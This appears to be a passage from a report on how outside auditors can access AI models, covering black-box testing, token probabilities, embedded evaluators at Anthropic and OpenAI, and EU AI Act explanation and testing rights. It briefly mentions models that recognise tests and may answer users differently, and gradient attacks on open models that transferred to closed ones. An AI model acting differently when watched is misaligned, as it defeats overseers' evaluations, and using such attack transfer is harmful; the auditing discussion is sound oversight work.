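One of their examples is a model that may be adapting its answers to users' politics. Queries can show only that it didn't do so in the conversations tested. They argue that it would be stronger evidence of equal treatment if a classifier trained on the model's activations could not tell conservative users from liberal ones. It would be, but the classifier could also fail because it is a poor one. Nor would its success prove unequal treatment. In Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment, the model's activations differed between two groups of mortgage applicants, but it approved both groups at equal rates.

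Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, because a reply to a query is certainly something the system did, while a suspicious document in the training data may have had no effect on anyone. With black-box access, an auditor can also use the same test on different companies' systems, repeat it easily, and try cases that have not yet occurred. Cen and Alur accept that auditors can't learn about a developer's intentions or working practices from queries, and suggest adding token probabilities or evidence from related open models where necessary. But they think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process, because audits designed around each individual system could not be done at scale.

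Both arguments rest on the fact that a black-box test measures the whole product, so its results are hard to dispute but difficult to trace to a cause.

The results from 2026 support parts of each position. Pando supports Casper and colleagues on explanations, since gradients identified the fields behind a decision better than the answers alone did. AuditBench weakens their claim about finding unexpected failures, because sending many varied prompts worked better than any white-box tool. The replay of the Mythos 5 incident supports Cen and Alur, since behaviour alone showed that a direct prohibition stopped most attacks. Cen and Alur's case is weaker for models that recognise tests, because those models may reply differently to users.

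Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis serves as a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the neighbourhood. In 55 pairs the lender denies only the application from the minority neighbourhood, and in 45 it denies only the other one. The gap is one percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of about two points. If the law presumes that the lender is fair, the auditor has not proved discrimination. But a lender that had to prove the gap was below two points would fail on the same data, and would then have a good reason to offer the auditor more queries or deeper access.

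### What commercial interfaces expose

Companies sell access to most of the leading models through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and some let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. These options differ between companies and between models from the same company.

| What the interface offers | What the auditor can do with it | What she still cannot do |
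|---|---|---|
| Text only | Edit prompts, run behavioural tests, use LIME or sampled SHAP on the similarity of replies | Read off how close a decision was |
| Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Measure the margin between two listed options with one query | Compute gradients |
| Fine-tuning | Look for abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out | Read activations, or trace an answer to the original training data |

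Token probabilities are especially useful for decisions with two options. The denominator in the softmax formula is the same for both, so it cancels:

z_A − z_B = ln(p_A / p_B)

An auditor with the weights would use the same number. The probabilities are less useful for estimating rare failures. Importance sampling, for example, needs the model's probability for a reply that a different model wrote, and some interfaces can't provide this because they report probabilities only for the model's own replies.

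A fine-tuning service computes gradients on the company's servers, but the customer never sees them. Casper and colleagues note that some attack methods estimate gradients from large numbers of queries, which is very inefficient. If a prompt has 20 tokens and each embedding contains 4,096 numbers, changing one number at a time takes 81,920 extra forward passes. With the weights, one backward pass computes the full gradient. An ordinary text interface doesn't allow even the slow method, because it accepts only whole tokens.

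The auditor could compute gradients on an open model instead. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient method on an open model and then trying the result on the closed one. An auditor could similarly use attribution scores from an open model to decide which words to edit in a prompt for a closed one, though the scores would explain only the open model.

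### Outside assessors inside the companies

A few organisations have recently obtained much deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why they wanted it. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But some of the most serious risks arise earlier, when the developer is already using the model internally, and many depend on how well the developer monitors it. Models are also increasingly aware of when they are being tested, which is another reason to examine more than the final version.

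On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

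A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Goodfire is a company that analyses the internals of models, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in detail. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some stage of its training.

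| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
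| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, the model's attempts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, internal tests, past transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

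These agreements include some training data, but the published terms do not guarantee access to gradients. Goodfire's work on model internals may well involve gradients. Apollo Research comes closest to having what influence functions require, since OpenAI gives it checkpoints, relevant training data and computing power for its own tests, but not the whole training corpus. METR will see a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, a kind of record that the researchers who replayed the Mythos 5 incident lacked. Its terms at OpenAI describe generating replies by sampling from the checkpoints. At Anthropic, METR's access to gradients presumably depends on whether the company's risk assessors have it.

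Critics say OpenAI has given less than it promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its staff must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce writes that its own six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-level access.

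The restriction on conversations can make a model's behaviour harder to explain. For example, an employee who designed Mythos 5's training might have answered some of the questions that the replay left open. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the conclusions.

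Restrictions on publishing can affect readers as much as restrictions on access. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR also saw models' unedited reasoning. Apart from exceptions noted in that report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access brings assessors closer to the information companies most want to protect, but the two reports covered different subjects, so it may not be the reason for the heavier redactions.

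A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full November report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused, saying that the missing information could help other developers advance faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This seems a reasonable compromise, as MPs could read the report without Anthropic's competitors seeing it.

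OpenAI has agreed to a similar arrangement with Transluce, whose complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI approved each request, so readers of the report will at least know which questions the assessors could not investigate.

There is still no common standard for auditors' access. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should be able to see, how they should report it or who should pay them. EconoTimes reports that the company has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators.

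### A right to an explanation and a power to test

The agreements with assessors mainly concern dangers such as deception and loss of control. They do little to help a person whose bank used a model to deny her a loan. In the European Union, she may have a legal right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

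The duty to explain falls on the organisation that used the system, in this case the bank. If the bank rents a model through a commercial interface, it can't compute gradients or search the training data. It can still describe its procedure, pass on the reason the model generated, or edit the application and report which changes would have led to approval.

In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on what explanation the General Data Protection Regulation requires for an automated credit assessment. A phone company had refused a customer a contract because of such an assessment. The court held that a complex formula alone would not be an adequate explanation, but that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation with black-box access, though the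 applicant would find it hard to verify.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models, which companies build into many different products. The office can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a model complies with the Act when the developer's documents are insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article doesn't mention gradients, but "other technical means" could include running an auditor's program on the weights.

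Under a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, even when there is no official investigation. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators but find none. The code calls for adequate access, but it does not guarantee every outside evaluator the weights or gradients.

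These rules apply from different dates. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on the same day, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk uses but is in a different chapter from those requirements, so people could disagree about when applicants can first rely on it.

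A right to an explanation and a power to test a model cannot replace each other. Suppose a bank's system denies 30% of applications from one neighbourhood and 20% of otherwise identical applications from another. An applicant who requests an explanation under Article 86 might correctly learn that her debts were too high and still know nothing about the gap. The AI Office could evaluate the underlying model thoroughly without seeing the bank's prompt, its filters or her application. To find the gap, an auditor would need to run pairs of applications that differ only in neighbourhood through the bank's own system.

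Other parts of the law come closer to requiring such a test. Article 74 of the AI Act gives national authorities access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, and to their source code if other checks prove insufficient. As Cen and Alur describe, New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit before an employer first uses an automated hiring tool and every year afterwards, with a summary made public. The audit can reveal unequal treatment across many applicants, but it doesn't explain why the employer rejected a particular applicant.

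### Gradients without a copy of the weights

An auditor can compute a gradient without her own copy of the weights if she can run her program on the computers that hold them. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. In one proposed version, the developer gives her a mock model and mock data to write and test her program on, then runs the program on the real ones. This would suit gradient attribution well, because she could first try the program on an open model with a similar design.

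However, the results can reveal the weights. If a program returns an activation of 0.5 and its product with a weight, 0.15, the auditor can work out that the weight is 0.3. If she sees only the sum of these products for a unit with 768 inputs, she can still solve for all the weights after 768 sufficiently different observations. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure that lets a developer object to a particular request and has someone rule on the objection.

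A developer could also return only one attribution score per token. For the 20-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the auditor would get 20 numbers instead of 81,920, which would reveal far less about the weights. But she would have to trust that the developer had run her program correctly on the right model. She could partly check the scores by deleting the highest-scoring words from the prompt, submitting it through the public interface, and seeing whether the answer changes.

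Influence functions are harder to offer in this way. An auditor who receives only documents' scores and index numbers can't judge whether the documents are relevant, so she needs to read at least the highest-ranked ones. Some of these may be private or under copyright. The computation is also expensive. OpenAI is covering the computing costs of Transluce's pilot, which makes the work affordable but leaves the assessor dependent on the company it is assessing.

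Auditors who work at the developer's offices don't need a specially designed interface and can change their methods as they go. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 experts to inspect nuclear facilities on site. On-site work requires travel, equipment and security checks, and the developer may also influence who does it. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends, though it can screen them only for issues such as security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A journalist or a small university group is unlikely to get access on these terms.

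Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal a model and misuse it. While lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They argue that confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already follow, could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level a company accepts from its own employees. Employees may even pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

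This is a good answer to the fear of stolen weights, but it does not fully answer White's objection that competitors could learn from a published report, however securely the auditors worked. That objection applies much less to attribution scores for a single prompt than to a description of how a company trains its models, so competition alone is not a good enough reason for a developer to refuse to compute such scores for an auditor.
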